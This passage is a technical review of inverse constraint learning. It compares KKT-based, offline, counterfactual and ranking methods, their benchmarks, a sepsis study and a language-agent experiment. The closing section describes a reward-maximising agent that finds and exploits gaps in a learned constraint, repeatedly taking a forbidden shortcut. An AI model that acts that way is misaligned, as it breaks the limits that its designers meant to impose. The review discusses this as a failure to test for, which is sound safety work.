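Later methods analyze the demonstration itself instead of searching for better ones. They use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the best solution to a constrained problem must satisfy under mild assumptions.

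Suppose a robot chooses how far to travel along a corridor. Its reward is $r(x)=-(x-5)^2$, which is highest at 5 metres, but a hidden rule forbids going past 3. Writing the rule as $c(x)=x-3\le0$, the KKT conditions are

$$r'(x)=\lambda\,c'(x),\qquad \lambda\ge0,\qquad \lambda\,c(x)=0,\qquad c(x)\le0 .$$

The expert stops at 3, where the reward still has a slope of $-2(3-5)=4$. Going further would increase the reward, so something must be stopping the expert. The first condition gives $\lambda=4$, and because this isn't zero, the third condition requires $c(3)=0$. The limit is therefore at exactly 3. If the expert had stopped at 5, the slope and the multiplier would both be zero, and the limit could be at 5 or at 6, or there could be no limit at all.

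Chou and colleagues' sampling would find the same limit by inferring that the positions between 3 and 7 are unsafe, since each earns more reward than stopping at 3. The KKT conditions need only the slope where the expert stopped, so they also work for locally optimal experts, who may have missed a better option far away.

For a trajectory, the conditions must also account for how each step affects the next. With states $x_t$, controls $u_t$ and dynamics $f$, the learner forms

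$$L=\sum_t\Big[-r(x_t,u_t)+\lambda_t\,c(x_t,u_t)+\nu_t^\top\big(x_{t+1}-f(x_t,u_t)\big)\Big]$$

and requires its slope to be zero in every state and control. The extra multipliers $\nu_t$ represent the laws of motion. Without them, the learner would mistake the robot's inability to jump straight to the goal for a prohibition.

#### Straight-line limits

*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) applies these conditions to affine constraints, which have the form $c^\top x\le d$. In two dimensions, the boundary is a straight line. The method requires linear dynamics and a known quadratic cost.

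If the learner can identify which states lie on a boundary, it can recover that boundary exactly. Suppose the expert reaches a boundary at (0, 4) and (2, 3). Only the line $x+2y=8$ passes through both points. If the expert also visits (1, 1), where $x+2y=3$, the permitted side must be $x+2y\le8$. In $n$ dimensions, the learner needs $n$ linearly independent states on each boundary.

Usually nobody knows which states touch a boundary. Papadimitriou and Li then search for the constraint and multipliers that come closest to satisfying the KKT conditions. With the constraint fixed, finding the multipliers is a least-squares problem, and the reverse is also true, so the algorithm alternates between the two. This converges to a point where neither step improves the fit, though a different starting guess might lead to a better one. (The proof needs a small penalty on large multipliers, which the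 experiments leave out.)

The number of constraints may also be unknown, so the method adds them one at a time until the fit stops improving noticeably. As published, it always returns at least one constraint, even if the expert was free to go anywhere. Papadimitriou and Li suggest changing the initial setting when this matters.

The method was tested on a two-dimensional navigation task with two constraints and eight-step trajectories. With ten demonstrations, it identified much more of the permitted region than an earlier KKT method that marks out safe boxes around the demonstrations. Both methods wrongly permitted a similar share of the forbidden region. Much of the new method's advantage comes from assuming straight boundaries, which lets it extrapolate far from the data. With a single noisy demonstration, one of the inferred boundaries was sometimes badly wrong.

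The method also worked on a simulated robot arm whose movements differed slightly from the linear model. But Papadimitriou and Li chose starting points that would make the arm interact with the constraints, and ordinary demonstrations might not interact with them.

### Learning from logs that include violations

The methods above need a model of how the system moves. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) instead presents an offline method, ICSDICE, which learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. It needs one set of records from the expert and another from less careful policies, which may have broken the constraint.

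A policy's distribution describes how often it visits each state and takes each action there. A distribution is superior if it earns more reward than the expert's. If the expert is the best policy that obeys the constraint, every superior distribution must break the constraint. This is Chou and colleagues' argument applied to average behaviour instead of single trajectories.

The learner builds superior distributions by reweighting the recorded steps. Suppose the second set of records contains 100 trips, 20 over the lower bridge (the lion's) and 80 over the upper one. Multiplying the weights of the lower-bridge trips by 5 and those of the upper-bridge trips by zero produces the distribution of a policy that always takes the lower bridge. This distribution is superior because its average reward is −3, compared with −5 for the expert. The cost function must put it over the budget while keeping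 the expert within it, so the lower bridge gets a high cost. A preference for sparse costs discourages the learner from also penalising the harmless path to the bridge.

If none of the 100 trips had used the lower bridge, reweighting them could not have produced one that did, and the learner would have no evidence against the bridge. The method therefore needs records of violations, or at least of behaviour that comes close to them. The standard benchmark has 50,000 expert steps and 200,000 steps from other policies for each of five simulated robots. Zhang and colleagues report that 23% to 74% of those other steps break the constraint, depending on the robot. Collecting this data on real machines would mean tens of thousands of violations for each robot.

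Quan and colleagues report that ICSDICE recovered constraints accurately, outperformed the other methods they tried, and worked in high-dimensional environments. In later tests, described below, Zhang and colleagues found many violations when agents used the constraints ICSDICE had inferred.

Burnwal, Bhatt and colleagues propose another offline method, OSIL, for records without rewards or safety costs. Someone marks certain trajectories as non-preferred, and the learner estimates how likely a given behaviour is to belong to that group and uses this estimate as the cost. The method still needs records of past bad behaviour.

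### Imagining better-paid alternatives

Zhang and colleagues' method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), is meant to learn a constraint without equations of motion or recorded violations. It first trains a neural network on the expert's recorded states and controls to predict the next state. It then uses this network to predict what would have happened if the expert had acted differently.

For each imagined alternative, the method takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, adds random noise to the controls and predicts the result. It also runs the expert's original controls through the same model, so that both predictions share some of the same errors. It then compares the two by

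$$\hat J=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r(x_h,u_h)+\gamma^H\hat V(x_H),$$

where $H=24$ and $\hat V$ estimates the reward still to come after the last step. Without $\hat V$, a robot that lunged forward and was about to fall over would look like an improvement.

The learner keeps only the alternatives that earn a higher reward than the expert. In the corridor, moving from 3 metres to 3.5 raises the reward from −4 to −2.25, so the learner treats 3.5 as forbidden. Moving to 2.5 lowers the reward to −6.25, so the learner discards that alternative.

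Zhang and colleagues prove that this reasoning is sound if the expert is globally optimal and both the model and the estimate of future reward are exact. If a better alternative obeyed the constraint at every step, the expert could have followed it, continued in the best permitted way, and earned more than the optimal trajectory, which is impossible.

#### The two training losses

A second neural network, $\hat c$, represents the constraint and should be positive where behaviour is forbidden. One part of its training uses the imagined alternatives:

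$$\mathcal L_{\text{CF}}=\text{average over kept alternatives of }\max\big(0,\;m-\bar c\big)^2 .$$

Here $\bar c$ is the mean of $\hat c$ along the alternative, and $m$ is a margin, set to 1 for the robots. The proof guarantees only that each alternative contains at least one forbidden step, but the loss raises the average over all 24 steps, so harmless steps can get high values too.

The other part uses the expert's own steps:

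$$\mathcal L_{\text{KKT}}=\text{average of }\;\|\nabla\hat L_t\|^2+10\max(\hat c,0)^2+0.01\,(\lambda_t\hat c)^2+0.1\,|\hat c| .$$

The first term applies the slope condition to each step separately. The second penalises marking the expert's behaviour as forbidden, and the third applies the condition that a multiplier is zero away from the boundary. The last keeps the network from placing the expert far inside the permitted region. The learner uses a formula to compute each multiplier $\lambda_t$ from the current value of $\hat c$, so it doesn't have to solve for the multipliers.

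Zhang and colleagues trained versions with only one of the losses to see what each contributes. They tested how well $\hat c$ ranked forbidden steps above permitted ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training | Average ranking score | Typical mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined alternatives only | 0.78 | forbids every recorded step |
| KKT loss only | 0.56 | permits too much on four of five robots |
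| Both | 0.75 | permits somewhat too little |

The alternatives show which kinds of behaviour are worse, but the learner needs the expert's steps to decide where to set the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Agents trained with only the first loss earned almost no reward on most of the robots.

#### Results against the offline baseline

The first comparison used four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles. CF-KKT learned from about 30,000 safe steps, and ICSDICE had another 7,000 steps that could include violations. The overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions, measured by IoU, averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE. The test always counted the highest-scoring 15% of the maze as forbidden, so these scores reflect how well each method located the obstacles but not how well it estimated their size.

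When a route planner then used the learned maps, the agent was inside an obstacle on 4% to 9% of steps with CF-KKT's maps and 14% to 21% with ICSDICE's. Even with the true map, the figure reached 6% in one maze, because the controller cut across the corners of obstacles.

The second comparison used the five robots in the benchmark. The table gives the average number of violating steps in an episode of up to 1,000 steps, over ten random seeds.

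| Robot | Hidden limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | total speed of four joints | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | angle of the foot | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half Cheetah | horizontal position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT had fewer violations on every robot. It also earned more reward in the Ant joint test and on Hopper, but less in the other three tests. The difference on Half Cheetah is small compared with the variation between seeds.

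These experiments still used some unsafe data. CF-KKT learned the constraint from safe demonstrations, but Zhang and colleagues then trained each agent's policy on the benchmark's other records, after removing steps that violated the learned constraint. They did this to match the procedure for ICSDICE. Someone with only safe demonstrations would need another way to train the policy, which might then perform differently.

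Fewer violations also don't mean the constraint is accurate. In the Ant joint test and on Hopper, CF-KKT's ranking scores were 0.62 and 0.60, not far above chance. Its score on Half Cheetah was 0.99, yet that robot still had 54 violations per episode.

#### How realistic are the alternatives?

At least 92% of the alternatives the learner kept contained a state that was actually forbidden. On Half Cheetah, none of them broke the position limit at the first step, but 83% did at the last. The robot needs time to reach the forbidden area, so a learner that looked only one step ahead would have missed the constraint.

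This check doesn't show how much the reward comparison helps. The noise in the robot experiments is so strong that more than 60% of the altered controls end up at their maximum or minimum. In the Ant joint test, every alternative the learner kept was already in violation after one step, but jerking a robot's joints at random might be enough to cause that. Zhang and colleagues compared the kept alternatives with the benchmark's other records. Comparing them with the rejected alternatives would show what the reward comparison adds.

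Strong noise also takes the model far from the expert's behaviour, which is all it has seen. Zhang and colleagues list this dependence on the learned dynamics as a limitation. They do analyse how errors in the dynamics affect a simpler version, in which the designer knows the form of the constraint and the learner only has to find its parameters. Let $\psi$ be the weights of the dynamics network and $z$ the recovered parameters together with all the multipliers. For small errors,

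$$\|z-\hat z\|\;\lesssim\;K\,\|\psi-\hat\psi\| .$$

With $K=3$, an error of 0.01 in the weights could shift the solution by about 0.03. $K$ becomes large when the demonstrations barely determine the constraint. The result doesn't cover large errors or CF-KKT itself. It also assumes a smooth dynamics model, but the networks in the experiments use ReLU units, which are not smooth everywhere.

The simpler version needs very little data. Given the obstacle's centre and one demonstration in each test, it estimated the obstacle's radius as 0.22 for a swimming robot, where the true value was 0.20, and exactly right for a quadcopter. Its Ant estimate, described earlier, put the limit at −2.05 instead of −3, which is 0.95 too strict. ICSDICE, given the same form of constraint and more data, put it at −3.99. That error is about the same size but more dangerous, because it lets the robot enter the forbidden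 area.

CF-KKT also needs a known, differentiable reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the reward with a network trained to predict its values, violations on Half Cheetah rose from 54 to 134 per episode. Also training the network to match the reward's slope reduced violations to 51, but learning the slope required access to the true reward.

### Learning from ranked demonstrations

When records of bad behaviour already exist, the method of Papadimitriou and Brown mentioned earlier can learn from trajectories that a person has sorted into ranked groups, such as good, bad and very bad. It only scores recorded trajectories, so it doesn't need a model of the system's dynamics.

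Let $\bar R_i$ be the average reward per step of trajectory $i$, including any penalties. The model gives the probability that trajectory $i$ ranks above trajectory $j$ as

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{\beta\bar R_i-m}}{e^{\beta\bar R_i-m}+e^{\beta\bar R_j}},$$

where $m$ is a margin for that pair of groups. With $\beta=1$ and no margin, a reward difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. With a margin of 3, the probability drops to 0.27, and the difference has to reach 5 to bring it back to 0.88. A larger margin therefore leads the learner to infer a larger penalty. This lets it distinguish hitting a pedestrian from brushing against a branch, even though both rank below safe driving.

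The learner samples possible penalties much as the earlier Bayesian method samples forbidden sets. Each feature has a penalty and a switch that turns it on or off. At each step, the sampler proposes a change to one penalty or switch. It always accepts a change that explains the rankings at least as well, and sometimes accepts one that explains them worse. A version without switches gave penalties to features unrelated to the constraint.

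Sorting trajectories into groups takes much less work than comparing them one pair at a time. In a navigation test with 60 trajectories in each of three groups, sorting provided 10,800 comparisons. The two forbidden areas had true penalties of 10 and 100. The learner identified both areas without margins, but it estimated their penalties more accurately with margins. To set the margins, Papadimitriou and Brown assumed a person could judge the gap between bad and very bad to be about four times the gap between good and bad. They took this ratio from the true rewards, so a real person's estimate might be less accurate.

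They also compared the method with that of Gaurav and colleagues on Half Cheetah and Ant, where the robots incurred a penalty beyond positions 8 and 10. With 100 good and 100 bad trajectories, the new method's typical error was about 0.3 for Half Cheetah and 0.4 for Ant. The older method put both limits near the starting point, with errors of about 8 and 10. But it received 200 trajectories labelled as good, some of which broke the constraint, whereas the new method had correct labels. The new method took just under an hour on each robot, and the older one took about six hours.

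### What each method needs

| Method | Demonstrations | Reward | Dynamics | Records of violations | Form of the constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chou and colleagues | safe and near-optimal | known | known | no | cells of a grid |
| Papadimitriou and Li | safe and near-optimal | known, quadratic | known, linear | no | straight boundaries |
| Quan and colleagues | expert's and others' | recorded | not needed | yes, in practice | not needed |
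| Zhang and colleagues (CF-KKT) | safe and near-optimal | known, differentiable | learned from the demonstrations | no | not needed |
| Papadimitriou and Brown | ranked groups | known, except for penalties | not needed | yes | known features or a formula |

For a robot arm or vehicle with well-understood motion, the first two methods make the best use of a few demonstrations. Operators of a plant with years of logs, including past faults, could use the methods of Quan and colleagues or Papadimitriou and Brown without causing new faults. Creating violations just to use these methods would make little sense. CF-KKT suits a system with neither a good model nor a record of violations, but it needs tens of thousands of safe steps, and its model may be wrong about behaviour that nobody has tried.

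All five methods require a known or recorded reward, so a wrong reward can still lead them to infer a limit that doesn't exist.

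## Testing a learned constraint and putting it to use

A learner can finish training with an incorrect constraint and show no sign of the error. Designers have five main tests for such errors, but each misses some.

### Five tests

Suppose the lion example also includes a long, safe footpath. The rewards are −3 for the lower bridge, −5 for the upper bridge and −9 for the footpath, and the true constraint forbids only the lower bridge. The table shows how three wrong constraints would perform.

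| The constraint forbids | Predicts held-out demonstrations? | Free of false alarms on safe trips? | Free of true violations? | Matches the expert's reward? | Works if the upper bridge closes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | no | yes | no | exceeds it | no |
| the lower bridge and the footpath | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| every route | no | no | yes | no | no |

Held-out demonstrations are ones the designer keeps back from training. With $\beta=1$, the model gives the upper bridge a probability of 0.12 if nothing is forbidden, 0.98 under the true constraint, and 1 if the footpath is forbidden too. If every held-out trip uses the upper bridge, adding the false ban on the footpath therefore fits slightly better than the true constraint alone. Similarly, Scobee found that the paths of the volunteers who walked around an obstacle were easier to predict when the model included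 three false prohibitions. The designer should hold back whole trajectories, and preferably whole experts, because neighbouring steps of one trajectory are so alike that predicting them is a weak test.

Testing a constraint for false alarms requires behaviour that is known to be safe but that the expert didn't show, such as a walk along the footpath. If a constraint wrongly forbids 0.1% of safe steps and the errors are independent, it will flag about 63% of safe trips lasting 1,000 steps. Without this test, excess prohibitions are easy to miss. On four 7×7 grids, Liu and colleagues found that most methods learned policies close to the expert's, yet the inferred constraints were usually larger than the true ones. The false-alarm test can't detect missing prohibitions, because a constraint that forbids nothing would pass it.

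The most direct test is to count violations of the true constraint, but an agent can pass it without completing its task. IQ-Learn, for example, imitates the expert without learning a constraint. In one of the mazes that Zhang and colleagues used, an agent trained with IQ-Learn was inside an obstacle on only 0.1% of steps, but it reached the goal from only 5 of 20 starting points.

Papers also count violations differently. Liu and colleagues report the share of episodes with at least one violation, whereas Zhang and colleagues report the number of violating steps. In Zhang's tests, the Half Cheetah robot averaged 54 violating steps per 1,000-step episode. By Liu's measure, that average could be a violation rate of 100%, if every episode had 54 violating steps, or about 5%, if one episode in 18 was spent entirely in the forbidden area and the others never entered it.

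Comparing the agent's reward with the expert's exposes an agent that does nothing, but breaking a constraint usually raises the reward. In another of the mazes, a route planner with the true map of the obstacles scored −58.2. With the map from the offline method ICSDICE, it scored higher, at −45.8, but spent 17% of its steps inside obstacles. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by counting reward only up to the first violation, which requires knowing the true constraint. When the true constraint is unknown, a reward well above a competent expert's is a warning sign of violations, though the agent may simply be better at the task. A low reward could come from a fault in either the learned constraint or the policy training. Training a second agent under the true constraint, where one is available, helps to tell which.

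The last test gives the agent a new task, body or environment. This can reveal errors that don't show up in the original task. For example, the baseline constraints in Anwar and colleagues' experiments kept new robots from earning reward. But the test covers only the changes that the designer thinks to try, and a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the constraint fits the demonstrations poorly. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* shows that a learned constraint can depend on the dynamics of the system that produced the demonstrations, so it may not transfer to a system with different dynamics.

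### A benchmark with planted constraints

Nobody knows exactly which limits human drivers respect, so researchers can't check a constraint learned from their driving. Liu and colleagues built their 2023 benchmark around limits they chose themselves. They trained an expert agent that knew the limit, recorded its behaviour and discarded any trajectory that violated the limit. The learner then had to recover the limit from the remaining trajectories.

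Five of the tasks use the simulated robots described earlier. Walker has the same position limit of −3 as Half Cheetah and Ant, and Swimmer must stay at or below 0.5. The pendulum task is harder because the best place to balance is a strip only 0.005 wide, right next to the forbidden region. The robot earns ten times as much reward per step to the left of −0.01 as to the right of 0, but it must not go past −0.015.

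The other two tasks use recorded traffic from the highD dataset, but their experts are still trained agents. According to *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), highD contains about 110,000 vehicle trajectories, which drones filmed over six German highways near Cologne in 2017 and 2018. Each recording covers about 420 metres of road. Liu and colleagues divided the recordings into 3,041 scenarios. In each one, the agent takes over a car and must reach a destination without crashing, leaving the road or running out of time. One task has a speed limit of 40 m/s (144 km/h), and the other requires a distance of at least 20 metres from other cars.

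The table adds two baselines, a GAIL variant and a plain classifier, to the earlier scores for MECL and the variational method. The scores are again the violation rate and the reward before any violation. Both baselines work much like those that Anwar and colleagues used.

| Task | GAIL variant | Plain classifier | MECL | Variational method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half Cheetah | 0%, 3,480 | 47%, 870 | 40%, 3,020 | 0%, 3,810 |
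| Ant | 0%, 7,210 | 0%, 12,000 | 0%, 8,550 | 2%, 13,700 |
| Pendulum | 100%, 0.85 | 58%, 5.73 | 73%, 1.02 | 39%, 6.64 |
| Walker | 0%, 28 | 0%, 49 | 19%, 127 | 7%, 93 |
| Swimmer | 42%, 578 | 84%, 141 | 88%, 64 | 59%, 191 |
| Driving, speed limit | 14%, −19.3 | 33%, −0.29 | 31%, 0.97 | 24%, −0.90 |
| Driving, distance limit | 19%, −17.0 | 33%, 3.84 | 41%, 2.15 | 31%, 4.60 |

The GAIL variant shows why violation rates need to be read alongside rewards. It never broke the limit on Walker, but it earned less than a quarter of MECL's reward. It had the fewest violations on both driving tasks, largely because it drove so badly that its car left the road far more often than the others. The remaining methods drove better but still broke the planted rule in 24% to 41% of runs, and they struggled to avoid collisions. Their rewards on the speed task vary too much to rank, with standard deviations of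 more than 11. When Liu and colleagues imposed both driving limits at once, violation rates hardly changed but rewards fell considerably.

They also added random noise to the robots' movements. The methods performed well until the noise reached the highest of three levels. Moderate noise even reduced violations for MECL and the plain classifier, because they learned stricter constraints under it.

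Demonstrations that violated the constraints did more damage. Liu and colleagues made the expert agents take random actions until 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. The learners then committed more violations and received lower rewards, especially the GAIL variant and the plain classifier. MECL was affected least, but its performance also dropped sharply at 80%. Random violations probably harm learning less than human ones, because people tend to break a rule repeatedly where doing so benefits them.

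#### Later results

Subramanian and colleagues report fewer violations and higher rewards than earlier methods on both driving tasks, with the confidence level set to 70%. On Half Cheetah, Zhang and colleagues specified that the constraint was a limit on horizontal position and used ICSDICE to estimate that limit. The estimate was −1.23 instead of −3, which would needlessly forbid 1.77 units of allowed positions. The estimate from Zhang and colleagues' own solver was almost exact.

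The variational method did well on the benchmark but not reliably on other tasks. Papadopoulos and Vouros tested it on the four Safety-Gymnasium tasks described earlier. In one, the agent had to circle within boundaries much like the benchmark's position limits. Its cost was 5, compared with 409 for an agent with no constraint, and it earned slightly more reward than the human. On the goal task, where hazards are scattered, its cost of 63 was higher than the unconstrained agent's 57. On the button and box tasks, the method reduced the cost to 35 and 56, but the rewards fell to −14 and −9, so the agent failed at both tasks.

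#### How planted limits differ from human ones

A fixed following distance of 20 metres doesn't match how people drive well. Liu and colleagues point out in their survey that drivers can follow closely in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but need more room at high speed or in bad weather. Recovering a single number doesn't show that a learner can recover a rule that varies with speed, traffic and weather.

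The benchmark's speed and distance limits also had to work in the simulator. Liu and colleagues tried speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s, but many cars were already going faster when the scenario began. They tried minimum distances of 40 and 60 metres, but even an agent given the rule kept driving off the road to obey it. They settled on 20 metres, which at the average speed of about 30 m/s is a gap of two-thirds of a second, compared with the recommended two seconds, or 60 metres.

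Many newer methods face even simpler constraints, such as the forbidden cells in the small grids that Shah and colleagues used in 2026.

### Evidence from roads, robots and hospitals

*DRIVE* (2025) infers constraints from inD, a collection of drone recordings of traffic at German intersections. At the start of training, the predicted forbidden areas were scattered across the map, but after 24 rounds they closely matched the real obstacles. On one measure, the highest success rates were 98% and 95% on two recorded tracks. Researchers could check the predicted areas against visible obstacles, but they can't do the same for an unwritten rule, such as the following distances that Gaurav and colleagues inferred from motorway drivers.

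Tests with robot hardware, and with people walking around obstacles, have mostly used constraints the researchers set up. Scobee and Sastry knew where the volunteers' obstacle stood, and Stocking and colleagues knew where theirs was on the model car's track. Jang and colleagues chose the rule their robot arm had to follow while carrying a tray. These experiments show that some methods work with human movement and real machines, but not that the methods can find a rule nobody knew beforehand.

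#### Treating sepsis

In medicine, the true constraint is usually unknown. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) studies treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using hospital records from the MIMIC-III database. It focuses on vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Its cost function takes the patient's history into account, because physicians may treat two patients with the same current readings differently.

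The method needs examples of unsafe treatment. To get them without experimenting on patients, it trains a model to imitate the records, uses the model to generate ten-step treatment sequences for an unrealistically high target reward, and treats those sequences as violations. This resembles Quan and colleagues' idea that a policy outperforming the expert must break a rule. The idea is less convincing here because physicians aren't perfect optimisers and some of the generated sequences could be better treatments.

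Fang and colleagues have no true constraint to compare against, so they rely on indirect checks, such as showing that mortality rises with the learned cost. But sicker patients die more often whatever treatment they receive, so a cost that measured only how ill a patient was would also pass this check.

The next check counts extreme doses, in micrograms per kilogram per minute.

| | Physicians | Earlier learned policy | Hand-written cost | Learned cost |
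| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doses above 0.75 | 2.27% | 7.44% | 0% | 0% |
| Changes of more than 0.75 | 2.45% | 21.00% | 0% | 0% |
| Highest dose | not given | not given | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The policy with the hand-written cost passes by never giving the drug. Fang and colleagues consider the learned cost more reasonable, but typical doses range from 0.1 to 0.2, and the highest dose given by the policy trained with it is near the bottom of that range. A patient who needed 0.3 would never get it. It is also unclear whether the right share of high doses is zero, since some of the physicians' high doses may have been mistakes but others may have been necessary.

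They also selected equal numbers of patients who had survived and died, then found the half whose actual doses were closest to the policy's recommendations. With a random policy, 50% of this half would be expected to be survivors. For both drugs combined, the share was 51.2% with the earlier learned policy, 58.9% with the new policy without any cost, and 60.0% with the new policy and the learned cost. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from a better policy model, and the 1.1-point gain from adding the learned cost is smaller than the standard deviations. Survivors may also have needed less medication, in which case a policy that recommends low doses for everyone would tend to match them.

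Finally, Fang and colleagues estimated from the records how well the policy would have done. It ranked best of ten policies under weighted importance sampling but worst under the doubly robust estimate. Because these estimates conflict, it is unclear whether the learned constraint would make patients safer.

### Language models

A common way to make a language model safer is to learn a cost from people's judgements. In Safe RLHF, one model learns to score a response's helpfulness and another its harmfulness. The language model is then trained to maximize the helpfulness score while keeping the harm score below a limit. This is a constrained problem like the others here, but the cost comes from people who label harm directly.

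To infer the constraint from behaviour, the learner would have to find responses that an expert avoided even though they would have scored higher. Suppose a pharmacist answers thousands of questions fully but declines to recommend a dose without knowing the patient's weight. If a complete answer would have earned a higher helpfulness score, the refusal is evidence of a rule. But the score must not already reward caution, because then it would explain the refusal without a constraint.

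Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, propose an approach between the two. Their learner receives demonstrations already sorted into good and bad, so it doesn't have to infer violations from reward that the demonstrators passed up. They suggest using the method to learn costs for toxic language and factual errors, but their only experiment is a 5×5 grid, where the agent reads a sentence naming its room. One room is dangerous, and a second becomes dangerous partway through. The learned constraint is a set of numbers for rooms and moves, not a rule in words.

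They tested the approach with DistilBERT, a small language model, over ten trials. Before the second danger appeared, the results were:

| Constraint | Reached the goal safely | Violations per episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| learned | 20% | 0 |
| none | 30% | 1.34 |
| written by hand | 90% | 0.08 |

The learned constraint's record of zero violations is less impressive because most of it comes from agents that never reached the goal. The success rate averaged 0.2 across ten trials, with a standard deviation of 0.4. That is the largest possible for this average, so the agent must have succeeded every time in two trials and never in the other eight. Using only an expert's behaviour to infer constraints on what a language model may say remains a proposal.

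### Using the constraint to control an agent

A designer can train a new policy under the learned constraint, give the constraint to a route planner as a map, or use it to filter an existing policy's actions. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) takes the filtering approach, building on the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues.

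A control barrier function $h(s)$ is positive in safe states and falls to zero at the edge of the unsafe region. In discrete time, a common version of the rule is

$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\kappa)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0<\kappa\le1 .$$

The filter changes the agent's proposed action as little as possible to satisfy this condition. Suppose $h$ is the distance to a wall, a slow robot is 10 metres away, and $\kappa=0.2$. The robot may then cover at most a fifth of the remaining distance in each step. If it tries to move 5 metres on the first step, the filter lets it move only 2. The closest it can get in the first three steps is 8, 6.4 and then 5.12 metres from the wall, so it slows down as it approaches and never hits the wall.

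The filter needs a safe region in which some permissible action always keeps the system safe. Distance alone can't define that region for a fast car, which may be unable to slow down enough. A constraint that matches the backward reachable tube is well suited to defining it, but only for a system with the same dynamics. The filter also can't correct the constraint, so it will let a dangerous action through if the constraint wrongly classifies the next state as safe.

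### How a deployed agent can still fail

Experts can have bad habits. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) reports that clinicians in MIMIC-III broke a set of rules based on sepsis guidelines 7.9% of the time, for example by giving high doses of vasopressors before enough fluids. Some of these decisions may have been justified. If violations were independent, discarding every ten-decision record that contained one would remove about 56% of the data. Designers also can't discard violations of a rule they don't know. For example, if all the expert drivers follow other cars too closely, the learner will infer that doing so is permitted, and held-out demonstrations from the same drivers will support that conclusion. Where written rules exist, the designer should enforce them directly as well. In the sepsis study,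 adding the guideline rules to training reduced the best policy's violations from 13.1% to 5.3%, below the clinicians' 7.9%.

Norms also change, and a learner will notice a lifted rule more easily than a new one. One expert doing something previously forbidden is enough to show that a rule was lifted, whereas a new rule shows up only as something experts stop doing, and old demonstrations count as evidence against it. If Germany introduced a general speed limit of 110 km/h, the highD recordings would still show experts driving faster. Under a strict likelihood, a single such trip would give the new limit zero probability. Designers should therefore record the date of each demonstration and remove those that predate a known change.

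A neural network also rates situations that no expert has met. One trained on highD, which contains only highway recordings, would still rate an icy city junction. Disagreement between several versions of the network can flag some of these cases, but versions trained on the same data may all make the same mistake. The designer must also decide what the agent should do when it is unsure. Stopping is usually safe before an intersection, as in Lindner and colleagues' simulation, but not in a motorway lane.

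An agent that maximises reward will find and exploit gaps in the constraint. Suppose 100 forbidden shortcuts would each earn more than the best permitted route, and the constraint has a 99% chance of blocking each one. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one shortcut is open, and a well-trained agent will take it on every trip. A test on randomly chosen shortcuts would still show an accuracy of about 99%. The designer therefore needs to test the constraint on the routes the trained agent actually takes, starting with those that earn more than the expert's, and repeat the test whenever the agent is retrained.
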